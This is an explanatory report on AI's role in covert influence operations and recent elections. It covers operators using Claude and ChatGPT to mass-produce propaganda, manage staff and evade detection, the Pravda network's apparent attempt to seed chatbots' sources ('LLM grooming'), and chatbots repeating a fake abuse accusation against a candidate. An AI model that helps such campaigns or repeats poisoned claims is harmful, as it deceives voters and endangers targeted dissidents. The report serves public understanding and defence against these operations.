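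Personal information can stay exposed after the operation that revealed it ends. OpenAI connected the Chinese campaign to a website that published personal details of more than 20 dissidents to pressure them. People listed in fafsearch have a similar problem, since changing a phone number won't make a stranger forget their political opinions. Anthropic didn't report how many people used the search engine, but a single hostile visitor could put someone in danger.

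Impersonation also damages trust between activists and the people who follow or know them. The Chinese user described creating fake accounts on Bluesky, a rival to X, before the real dissidents could establish themselves there. OpenAI found five accounts that appeared to impersonate Hui Bo, all created on the same day in December 2024. If he joined, his followers would have to work out which account was his. The impersonated Iranian activist's contacts have a harder problem, because the fake messages imitated his style. If they learn about the deception, they will have good reason to doubt his next genuine message.

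## How does AI change the running of an influence operation?

A campaign against one dissident can harm its target even if only a few dozen people see it. Most influence operations are meant to reach a much larger audience, so investigators need a common way to record how far each one spread. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

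### How the Breakout Scale works

Investigators look at where an operation's content appeared and whether anyone outside the operation passed it on. They then put the operation in one of six categories:

| Category | What investigators have to find | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | Content stays in one community on one platform | A Kenyan marketer's batches of political tweets |
| Two | Content is on several platforms but outsiders don't spread it, or it spreads between communities on one platform | A French agency's 70 invented news sites |
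| Three | Content is on several platforms and outsiders spread it there | A fake research institute, at the low end |
| Four | Media beyond social networks, such as radio or newspapers, carry it | A Russian operation at a Central African radio station |
| Five | A politician or celebrity amplifies it | A Russian hoax that began in Peruvian schools |
| Six | It brings about a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | None of these operations |

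A higher category doesn't always mean a bigger audience. One remark by a politician can put an operation in Category Five, while a station that broadcasts propaganda every day stays in Category Four. The scale also doesn't measure whether anyone believed the content.

Ratings of influence operations depend on what investigators know at the time. In October 2024, OpenAI put an operation called Stop News in Category Three, largely because it seemed to have formed partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional, and OpenAI acknowledged this.

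Companies also apply the scale differently. Anthropic gave a Category Three rating to one person in Bangladesh who produced fake news videos, because matching videos appeared on several platforms. But it found no evidence that the videos reached anyone beyond the accounts that posted them, so the case would be closer to Category Two under Nimmo's definition.

### Nearly 9,000 articles and few readers

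LKM Company, the French advertising agency that Anthropic caught, produced a lot of text that almost nobody read. Its network, which Anthropic calls GTG-54002, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on around 70 invented news sites.

The agency registered the sites' addresses within ten weeks in mid-2025 and ran them all on shared infrastructure. It gave each site invented reporters and a matching X account. More than 250 other X accounts, many with AI-generated profile photos, commented on the articles.

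Claude wrote some articles from scratch and rewrote others from real journalism. The agency specified the length, the layout and the number of links to other articles on the same site. It hoped the links would help the sites rank higher in search engines. Claude returned every article in the same format, so software could publish it automatically.

Claude rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences, or added a political angle to a story that had none. It also moved stories to unrelated countries and left out the original context. Without AI, the agency would have needed writers who knew each language and enough local politics to sound convincing.

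Anthropic put the network in Category Two because it found no sign that anyone outside the network had spread its articles. The 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) mostly supported the country's government on mining deals and the conflict with Rwanda. The DRC page was the network's most shared, but many early followers of the network's X accounts were fake personas with ties to the country, so the sharing is poor evidence of real interest.

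The automation also made the network easier to spot. On 11 September 2025 its supposedly independent sites published almost identical articles about the DRC and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. Anthropic stopped the operation early, so the sites might have found more readers if they had had time to climb the search rankings.

### A radio station in Bangui

A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, already had an audience because the operation supplied Radio Lengo Songo, a station that the Russian mercenary group Wagner created in 2017. Anthropic calls this operation GTG-04001.

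The operator chose the topics and talking points, then had Claude write scripts and posts that praised Russia and the country's government and attacked France and the opposition. The operator also told Claude to avoid the formatting habits that make AI text recognisable. The station broadcast the material daily, and Telegram channels and local news outlets spread it. The national broadcaster also aired some of it in exchange for places on a Russian training programme for journalists.

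Anthropic rated this operation Category Four, two levels above the French network. The difference is due to the radio station. AI gave one foreigner a cheap way to fill the station's airtime, but it didn't give the operation its listeners, since the station was on air five years before ChatGPT existed.

Four people who used Claude to prepare material for Russian state media also had established outlets for it. One wrote captions and scripts for RT, an international television channel, and at least some of that text went on air. But an established outlet doesn't guarantee a large audience. One post on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel had only about 2,000 views.

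The evidence for the Bangui operation is better than usual because some of it comes from outside Anthropic. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russian influence, tipped off the company. The project's report *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) then described invoices for both chatbots connected to a senior member of Politology in the Central African Republic. Politology is an influence organisation that grew out of Wagner's network, and the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, reportedly now controls it. Anthropic had linked the Bangui operator to Politology. The invoices support that link, but only Anthropic's records show what the operator did with Claude.

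### Managing people and reusing instructions

The Bangui operator also used Claude to manage the station's staff. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the president and to "Russia and its contingent", along with job descriptions and a procedure for dismissing people after three offences. The operator then had Claude score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep. When Claude pointed out that the scores rewarded political loyalty, the operator gave the criteria neutral names and carried on.

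Using AI to supervise propaganda staff gets less attention than using it to write fake articles, but it may matter as much. Someone who runs a propaganda outlet abroad has to check that local employees keep to the intended message, which normally takes managers who know the language and have time to read everything. With AI, one outsider can do much of this checking.

Three Iranian state propaganda institutions used Claude for planning. It wrote operating manuals, designed false identities, drew up schedules for spreading posts and helped plan the Supreme Leader's funeral. The institutions produced content in six languages and planned to work in 20. Anthropic thinks they would otherwise have needed a fully staffed office. However, a detailed plan may never be carried out, and the content Anthropic found in circulation was mostly on channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

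Operators have also started to store their methods in files. A typical file lists the campaign's goals, approved sources, banned words and rules for staying hidden. An AI agent reads it at the start of each session, so nobody has to explain the campaign again. An operator whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) used one such file in hundreds of sessions. In it, the operator told an AI persona called "Deadshot" to help dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, around the world.

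Members of the network that impersonated an Iranian activist on Telegram shared files of this kind with each other. In a conventional operation, new recruits have to learn the message from colleagues, and some of that knowledge is lost when experienced people leave. With shared files, people can produce consistent propaganda without meeting. One operator was preparing a course to teach the method.

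The Bangladeshi operator needed even less organisation. One program repeatedly prompted Claude for batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic found at least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories, or about 100 batches. A second program queued the finished videos on YouTube up to a month in advance. The operator wanted the stories to be simple "so even village people understand", and wrote that nobody knew the news was fake.

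### Influence sold as a service

LKM Company changed its political message to suit each client, a business Anthropic calls "influence-as-a-service". The client pays for a campaign without having to build one and can deny any connection if someone exposes it. Stoic, the Israeli firm that OpenAI caught in 2024, worked similarly.

An influence operation can closely resemble ordinary advertising. The Kenyan marketer had Claude write batches of 50 tweets praising a government minister over electricity prices, and used the same template to promote shops. Anthropic found the operation after a tip from OpenAI, which had seen the activity on its own service. The tweets never spread beyond a group of fake accounts and local influencers on one platform.

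BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, offered a more elaborate product. Its platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts, ran an invented news site called Malaysia Pulse and produced dossiers of made-up allegations against a Malaysian opposition politician. The news site also took articles from Russian and Chinese state media and removed mentions of their source. The company advertised the system as "military-grade" and sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

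Clients of such companies can't easily tell what they are paying for. The platform's dashboard let its user choose how many artificial views an account should get, and one request was for a million views on the Malaysian prime minister's account. It also recorded engagement in the millions for one senior official. Anthropic couldn't verify those figures because they came from the seller's own software. Even if they were right, a client could buy a million views without reaching any voters. AI lowers the cost of producing propaganda and of faking evidence that it works.

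### Fake institutes and invented journalists

Some operators use the names of real scholars to appear credible. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. Its website listed famous scholars such as Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama, and published an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The site attributed one article on migration to an Australian professor of food chemistry.

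The institute claimed to have at least three current or former experts from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. None of them had heard of the institute, according to the Council's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

AI had a small part in building the institute. People in Russia used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting its articles. The articles didn't come from OpenAI's models. The posts typically had few views, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the lower end of Category Three. It found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented the institute at conferences, but couldn't establish what they knew about the operators in Russia.

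In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more attempts to borrow credibility. One was a Russian operation in Latin America that OpenAI named Dark Clark, after a fictional manager called Mia Clark. The operators used her name to hire researchers for the Social Research Center, which claimed to study India's relations with Latin America. The researchers did real work and apparently did not know they were working for Russians. OpenAI called it the "most complex" front identity it had disrupted since it began publishing threat reports, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

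Dark Clark had its biggest success with a different hoax. The operators posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera. Bandera was a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) notes that a Peruvian news outlet covered one such event. After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

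The hoax worked because schools trusted an official-looking email and journalists reported what the schools did. That response took the operation to Category Five, the first at that level that OpenAI had reported disrupting, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026). The operators used ChatGPT to translate and edit, so it may have helped with the wording, but they could have done this without AI.

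The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and these reports helped OpenAI catch them. In some, the operators exaggerated the operation's successes or credited it with events it had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check the claims against public evidence.

The operators used AI more directly for some forgeries, having ChatGPT produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that at least some of the false claims spread widely enough for fact-checkers and officials to respond. OpenAI saw possible links between Dark Clark and Politology, the organisation connected to the Bangui radio operation, but couldn't confirm that the same people were responsible.

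The other operation in OpenAI's October report gives better evidence that AI can help propagandists get published. Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and write pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, they placed almost 100 articles, mainly on the war between the United States and Iran, in about a dozen outlets. Their AI-written social media comments drew little attention. OpenAI thought the operators might be working for a paying client but couldn't identify them.

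Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had been a shortcut for the Russians but had done more for the Iranians. It let them produce English that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which a similar Iranian operation would have struggled to do a few years ago. Middle East Monitor, a British website, published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors.

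One of the invented journalists did not have to fool an editor to post on the American site Daily Kos, because the section used lets anyone publish without review. One outlet that ran the articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, but far fewer people may have read the articles.

Influence operations used false fronts long before chatbots. NPR notes that OpenAI compared the research centre with a Russian operation from 2020 that posed as an independent news outlet. Overall, OpenAI judged that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

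The UAE-linked operation tried to gain credibility at the United Nations by copying the identity of a real Swiss organisation. It used Claude to write testimony for two people to deliver at the Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE. Anthropic gives inconsistent accounts of the result. In its overview, it says that ghost-written testimony was "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its description of the case, it says it couldn't confirm that any of the testimony reached its intended audience.

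### Covert campaigns about AI itself

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT users who were probably in China. One group posed as Americans and complained that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills. They had ChatGPT make comic strips about the prices power companies pay to secure future supply, then posted them on X with links to genuine news stories. The users probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients.

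The other group attacked American tariffs and technology policy. Its members asked for cartoons showing President Trump but never Xi Jinping, China's leader. They also appeared connected to a network of X accounts that falsely claimed hackers had exposed their ChatGPT data. OpenAI rated this campaign Category One and found no evidence that either campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

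Both groups also used ChatGPT for routine office work. The data-centre group had it polish work reports, format spreadsheets and write code to automate logins. The group's reports covered how to build believable accounts and keep them running for a long time, so the operators evidently knew they needed more than a supply of comments.

OpenAI has an interest in this subject because it needs data centres and one of the campaigns attacked it directly. Its evidence that the accounts were fake looks sound but has no bearing on whether data centres raise electricity prices. Many Americans make the same complaint for their own reasons, and a foreign campaign that hardly anyone saw shouldn't be used to discredit them.

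Anonymous publishers have also argued for the AI industry. Model Republic (2026), a publication of the watchdog group The Midas Project, investigated Acutus, an American news site that published 94 articles in less than four months without naming any editors or reporters. "Michael Chen", who contacted people as a reporter for the site, almost certainly didn't exist, and an AI detector judged one of his emails to be fully machine-written. In *AI Agents Linked to OpenAI Are Pretending to Be Human Journalists*, Landymore adds that many of the articles promoted AI and attacked its critics. He called the site's links to OpenAI circumstantial, and the company didn't respond to his questions before publication.

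Acutus apparently used its fictional reporters to get quotes from real experts. That is cheaper than hiring unsuspecting researchers, as Dark Clark did, and gives an article some of the same credibility.

### Writing for chatbots

Propagandists may also be able to reach people through chatbots. An AI developer might collect propaganda from the web when gathering text to train a model, or a chatbot might find it when searching the web for an answer. In either case, a website with few human visitors could still influence what people read.

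Researchers suspect that the Pravda network is trying this. The network consists of websites in dozens of languages that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin Telegram channels. VIGINUM exposed part of it in early 2024. A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The sites were awkward to use and seemed to attract few visitors, so the group suggested that they might be meant to influence AI models. It called this practice "LLM grooming" (LLM stands for large language model).

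NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested the idea in March 2025. It asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It put each claim to them in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. About a third of the 450 answers repeated the falsehood and nearly half corrected it. Fifty-six answers, or 12%, linked to the network's articles.

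Later that year Maxim Alyukov and colleagues published a smaller test of four chatbots in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to the network's sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references appeared mainly in answers to narrow questions on which reputable outlets had published little. The researchers found little evidence of successful grooming and concluded that the cause was probably a "data void", meaning a lack of good sources.

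The two tests are hard to compare because their questions differed. NewsGuard deliberately included loaded questions, which probably raised its figure. Its test shows that chatbots can repeat the network's claims, but it can't show that the network caused this, because the same claims also circulated on other sites. A link to one of the network's articles is better evidence that the chatbot used the article, but it doesn't show that the model was trained on it.

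The two explanations also overlap, because someone who publishes millions of pages will sometimes be the only source on an obscure subject, whether by design or by accident. The distinction matters more for deciding what to do. If the network's articles have affected a model's training, the developer may have to retrain or correct the model. If the chatbot is finding them through web search, the developer can block the sites or have the chatbot warn users when it has only one poor source. Reliable outlets can help by covering obscure false claims, though this may spread a rumour to people who would not otherwise have heard it.

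## What has AI done in recent elections?

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared on X in which a man falsely claimed that, when he was a schoolboy, James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, had sexually assaulted him. AI had probably generated the man, and researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian influence operation. Talarico won the seat two weeks later.

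### How the fake video of James Talarico spread

*Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico* (Shalev, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, describes how the operators prepared. They opened an X account in September under a real man's name and photograph, then waited a month. When they posted the video, fifteen bots shared it at once, and a right-wing account with 185,000 followers shared it too. The real man told the fact-checking site Lead Stories that the person in the video was "not me". Police in San Antonio, where Talarico used to teach, had no report of an assault.

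Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, attributed the video to Storm-1516 with high confidence. Darren Linvill of Clemson University reached the same conclusion after finding that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the group's earlier work, according to an Associated Press story carried by MPR News, *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026). The group had earlier used almost the same plot against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president in 2024. This is good evidence that Storm-1516 made the video, but it doesn't establish who ordered it. The Russian embassy didn't immediately respond to questions and has denied interfering in earlier American elections.

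Storm-1516 probably also made a video about Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio. The video imitated a newscast and attributed invented claims to Haya Akbik, a former intern for Brown. Hany Farid, a deepfake specialist at Dartmouth College, thought the operators had probably used AI to generate the Talarico video and to generate or alter the Brown video, which he called a "fairly low-tech fake". *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), from the little-known outlet YAC News, lists a third Democratic Senate candidate as a target.

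The operators used AI to create a convincing talking face. They could have stolen an identity, run the bots and timed the release for early voting without AI.

The Talarico video got more than 850,000 views in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. One post eventually passed 1.3 million views. These counts are a poor measure of the video's reach among Texas voters, because they include people in other states and countries, and people who scrolled past. The Associated Press still found copies online a week after the suspension, some with hundreds of shares.

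### Chatbots that repeated the accusation

The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard, the company that had tested chatbots on the Pravda network's claims, asked some of them whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. An accurate answer would have been that an anonymous account had done so in a video with no evidence behind it. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot instead repeated the false claim, as did AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its search results. The pages AI Overview cited didn't mention the accusation.

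In her Council on Foreign Relations article, Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, blames a data void. The accusation was less than a day old, so there was little reliable reporting for a chatbot to find. She thinks it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots.

An earlier test supports her explanation. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false Chinese, Iranian and Russian stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. The chatbots did "surprisingly well", but fact-checkers had already dealt with those stories, usually having had weeks or months to do so. A chatbot can therefore do well on known falsehoods and still fail in the last days of a campaign, when new ones appear and voters have the least time to check them.

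Brandt also argues that chatbots helped the claim reach a much broader audience than a social media post could. This is hard to accept as it stands, because nobody has published a count of how many people received the false answers. People who ask whether a candidate has been accused of abuse have probably already heard the rumour. For them, the chatbots confirmed the rumour more than they spread it, which may harm the candidate just as much.

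Relatively few Americans seem to ask chatbots about elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 8% of US adults, still roughly 20 million people, said they had asked one for information about the 2026 election. Most political questions to chatbots are factual, such as when the election is. Kevin Greene, a researcher at Princeton, found that answers about when, where and how to vote, and who is eligible, were accurate about 92 to 95% of the time, but less often when the question was in Spanish. A wrong answer about a registration deadline can keep someone from voting, even when no propagandist is involved.

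### Deepfaked celebrities

Another set of fakes had been circulating since early September. *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, describes AI-generated videos in which Robert De Niro, Julia Roberts and Cher appeared to urge people not to vote for Democrats. The clips carried the logos of real news organisations. Bot Blocker, a project that tracks pro-Russian bots, attributed them to Matryoshka, a Russian network separate from Storm-1516.

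In October Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, who sit on the congressional intelligence committees, said that a classified intelligence report had described a Russian campaign that used AI tools to discredit candidates and the elections. News coverage connected this statement with the celebrity videos, but the published evidence tying those videos to Russia came from Bot Blocker. Outsiders can't check the classified report, and Warner and Himes are both Democrats, whose party the videos attacked. But some of what they said was less convenient for their party, including that Russia might also target Republicans who support Ukraine and that the agencies had found no proven attempt to hack election systems or campaign networks.

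The celebrity videos seem to have had a small audience. Bloomberg found that the network inflated its view counts. A clip could gain 200,000 views in its first hour and then no more, with almost no likes or reposts. These videos would rank near the bottom of the Breakout Scale. The Talarico video would rank higher because a large account outside the operation shared it.

CISA, which had publicly identified some Russian videos in earlier elections, didn't respond to the Associated Press about the new ones. In an August interview, Larry Norden of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, had said that the federal government had stopped sharing information about threats with election officials (Hendrix, 2026, *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*).

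### Open use by American campaigns

By the time the Russian video appeared, American political groups had been publishing fake versions of Talarico for seven months. In March the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign organisation, released an advertisement showing an AI-generated Talarico in front of a Texas flag. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes the fake Talarico calling "radicalised white men" the country's greatest domestic terrorist threat, then adding "So true." Daniel Dale of CNN noted that the fake candidate spoke for more than a minute, longer than in any of the committee's earlier deepfakes. Farid told him that the deepfake was "hyper-realistic" apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture.

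A group called Citizens for Sanity then posted six AI-generated advertisements about Talarico within several days. In one, PolitiFact reports, an AI-generated Talarico thanks someone for helping him "reckon with my whiteness" while a woman hurries three children past him. In September, Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, also published a deepfake of him. According to The Advocate's *Ken Paxton’s new anti-trans attack on James Talarico is literally fake* (2026), it turned Talarico's real support for LGBTQ+ equality into a sermon he never gave.

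The Americans used their own names, while Storm-1516 used a stolen one. This matters because voters can discount an attack when they know an opponent paid for it, and punish a candidate who goes too far. But viewers can't tell which words are real just from knowing the sponsor. A deepfake that exaggerates a candidate's actual views may be harder to recognise than an absurd accusation, because it sounds like something the candidate might say.

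Many of the other advertisements didn't try to fool anyone. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes California advertisements that showed Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor and lost, as a gladiator in a packed arena. An advertisement in New York was less obviously fake. It showed Governor Kathy Hochul walking beside Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York City, and telling him "don't say affordable", which she never said. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that the advertisement had no AI label.

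American candidates had used AI in similar ways a year earlier. Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how John Reid, a Republican in Virginia, debated an AI version of his opponent, Ghazala Hashmi, who had declined to debate him and went on to win the election. In New York, Andrew Cuomo posted a deepfake advertisement against his opponent and soon deleted it.

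### Counting the advertisements

In May 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, began publishing a count of AI-made advertisements. Its report *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains the method. Researchers followed news reports about AI advertisements, searched for ones with an AI disclaimer and looked for AI images in the advertising they already monitor. The team had to confirm any that a staff member flagged. The spending figures are estimates from AdImpact, a company that tracks what advertisers pay.

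| Count | AI-made advertisements | Spending | From Republican sponsors | Without an AI disclaimer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | 33 | $19.7 million | Not stated | Not stated |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% | 69% |
| Mid-October | 220 | More than $137 million | 81% | 73% |
| After the vote | Not stated | $187 million | 90% | Not stated |

The October figures come from Greenwood (2026), *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, which also reports that Wesleyan found less than $50,000 of such spending in the 2024 cycle. The last row comes from Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, which credits Poynter, a journalism institute, but doesn't say who did the counting. Deck reports a more than 3,000-fold increase since 2024, which fits Wesleyan's earlier figure,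 so the $187 million may be an update of Wesleyan's count. It is safer to treat it as a separate estimate, because the newest release on Wesleyan's own list, from 30 October, is about government ethics rather than AI ads.

All these totals are probably too low, because a campaign can use AI without anyone noticing and no federal law requires it to disclose that use. Greenwood reports that 30 states require some kind of disclaimer.

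The totals measure what sponsors paid to show the advertisements, mostly to broadcasters and websites, not what they spent on AI. They include advertisements that AI only "enhanced", so one with a single AI-made background can count in full. They also don't separate deepfakes of opponents from jokes, such as those about gladiators, so the $137 million is not the amount spent on deepfakes. Wesleyan described the count in May as a new line of analysis, so some of the growth since 2024 may come from closer attention, but that can explain at most a small part of such a large rise.

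Spending on the AI-made advertisements found by May was small, equal to about 1% of all advertising spending in the races for Congress and governor. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) put that total at just under $2 billion. In September, advertisers spent over $112 million on the Texas Senate race alone in less than three weeks, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026).

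Republicans may have made so many more of these advertisements because, as they told Axios, they were cheaper and easier to produce than conventional ones (*GOP campaigns go all-in on AI*, 2026). In a survey of political consultants that Greenwood cites, Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to use AI every day. Some operatives warned Axios of a backlash, with reason, since 95% of likely voters in another poll said it was unacceptable to make a video of an opponent saying something they had never said.

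### Earlier and foreign elections

The best-known case before 2026 is the New Hampshire robocall. In January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the recording, and a magician made it with commercial voice-cloning software. AI's role is clear because the deception depended on the cloned voice. The call apparently had little effect, since Biden won the primary easily even though supporters had to write in his name.

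The public evidence doesn't support the claim, sometimes made by commentators, that AI overturned Romania's 2024 presidential election. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in most polls, unexpectedly won the first round in November, and the Constitutional Court annulled the vote in December. Before the annulment, the government declassified documents in which the intelligence services described coordinated TikTok accounts, undeclared payments to influencers and cyberattacks on election systems. Paid influencers and coordinated accounts can push a candidate up TikTok's recommendations without a language model. In its ruling, the court mentioned the opaque use of "artificial intelligence" and other digital technologies, but it didn't identify any particular AI-made content or say how much difference such content had made.

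There is specific evidence of AI use before Moldova's parliamentary election of September 2025, though the use was mundane. An undercover BBC reporter joined a network that promised to pay people for posting pro-Russian propaganda. The organisers told participants to write posts with ChatGPT, but not to rely on AI so heavily that the posts stopped looking genuine. Moldovan authorities were also investigating vote-buying, which does not depend on AI. The pro-European governing party kept its majority.

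Meduza notes that researchers accused Storm-1516, a foreign group, of interfering in Hungary's April 2026 election, and YAC News lists the opposition leader Péter Magyar among the group's targets. But the group could spread false stories without AI, so its involvement alone doesn't show that AI played a part. AI's role is clearer in a domestic case. In autumn 2025, Balázs Orbán, the political director of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán and no relation to him, shared an AI-made video in which Magyar appeared to announce pension cuts. Magyar said he would file a criminal complaint.

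AI played a smaller part in the 2024 American election than many people had expected. PolitiFact found that many of the misleading images and videos that spread widely were "cheap fakes", real footage deceptively edited without AI.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

AI can also help a politician who has never made a deepfake. Once voters know that convincing fakes exist, anyone caught on camera can claim that the real recording is fake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend".

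In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely said that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent the crowd in a photograph of her rally at Detroit's airport. Thousands of people had been there, and several news organisations had filmed the crowd. Trump had earlier said that the Lincoln Project, a group of anti-Trump conservatives, had used AI to fake his verbal slips in a montage it released. PolitiFact found that claim false too.

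These denials were easy to disprove because other cameras had recorded the same events. If a candidate says something damaging in private and one person records it, journalists may have no second recording to compare. Forensic experts can examine the file, but they may give only a probability, and possibly after people have voted.

In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation gained support among people who had read about it, but not among people who had watched a video of it. The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, when few people had seen a convincing AI video, so viewers may now be more willing to doubt what they watch.

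Talarico's case shows the opposite problem. His spokesperson correctly blamed "AI deepfakes, foreign bots, and conspiracy theories", but a guilty candidate could have issued the same statement. The evidence supporting the denial was the real man's disclaimer, the absence of a police report and the researchers' work on the accounts, none of which was available to voters who saw the video in its first few hours.

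### Did any of it change a result?

After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in advertising. Their party had paid for most of the AI-made ads and then lost heavily across the country. Talarico, whom Javaid calls one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won.

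These results make it hard to argue that AI-made attacks were decisive, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. Talarico might have won by more without them, and Republicans might have lost by more without their advertisements. The deepfakes might also have cost their sponsors votes by annoying people. A national swing, which has many causes, would hide a small effect in either direction. If Talarico had narrowly lost, many people would probably have blamed the Russian video, with no better evidence that it mattered.

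To measure the effect, researchers would have to compare voters who saw a fake with similar voters who didn't. In persuasion experiments, researchers do this by choosing at random who sees what, but nobody controlled who saw the Talarico video. The people who came across it on X probably followed politics more closely than most, and many had presumably already decided how to vote.

If campaigns are still learning, as the strategists believe, the 2026 results may also be a poor guide to later elections. Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads*, a shorter version of the story, that AI companies collected data during this campaign that will help them aim future advertisements at very specific audiences. The advertisements in Wesleyan's count mostly used AI to make the pictures. If campaigns used AI to choose a different message for each small group of voters, outsiders would find those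 advertisements harder to count because few people would see any one version.

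## Does AI-made persuasion change minds or votes?

A few minutes of conversation with an AI chatbot can change how people rate a policy or a candidate, often by more than a political advertisement would. Most of the change fades within months, and few people have such conversations outside paid research studies. Nobody has shown that AI-made persuasion changed the result of an election.

The best evidence comes from randomised experiments, in which researchers decide by lot who talks to a persuasive chatbot and who doesn't.

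### How far people move

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported the largest of these experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science* that December. They had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for one side, and rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and people ended up about 9.4 points closer to the model's side than the control group did. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained among the participants the researchers contacted again.

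Someone whose rating goes from 20 to 29 still disagrees with the statement, only less strongly, so a 9.4-point shift doesn't mean that 9.4% of people changed sides.

On the same day, Hause Lin and colleagues published experiments on real elections in Nature. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes how 2,306 Americans said whether they were likely to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris in 2024, then talked to a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. The researchers chose the chatbot's side at random so that they could compare people who had talked to opposing chatbots. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

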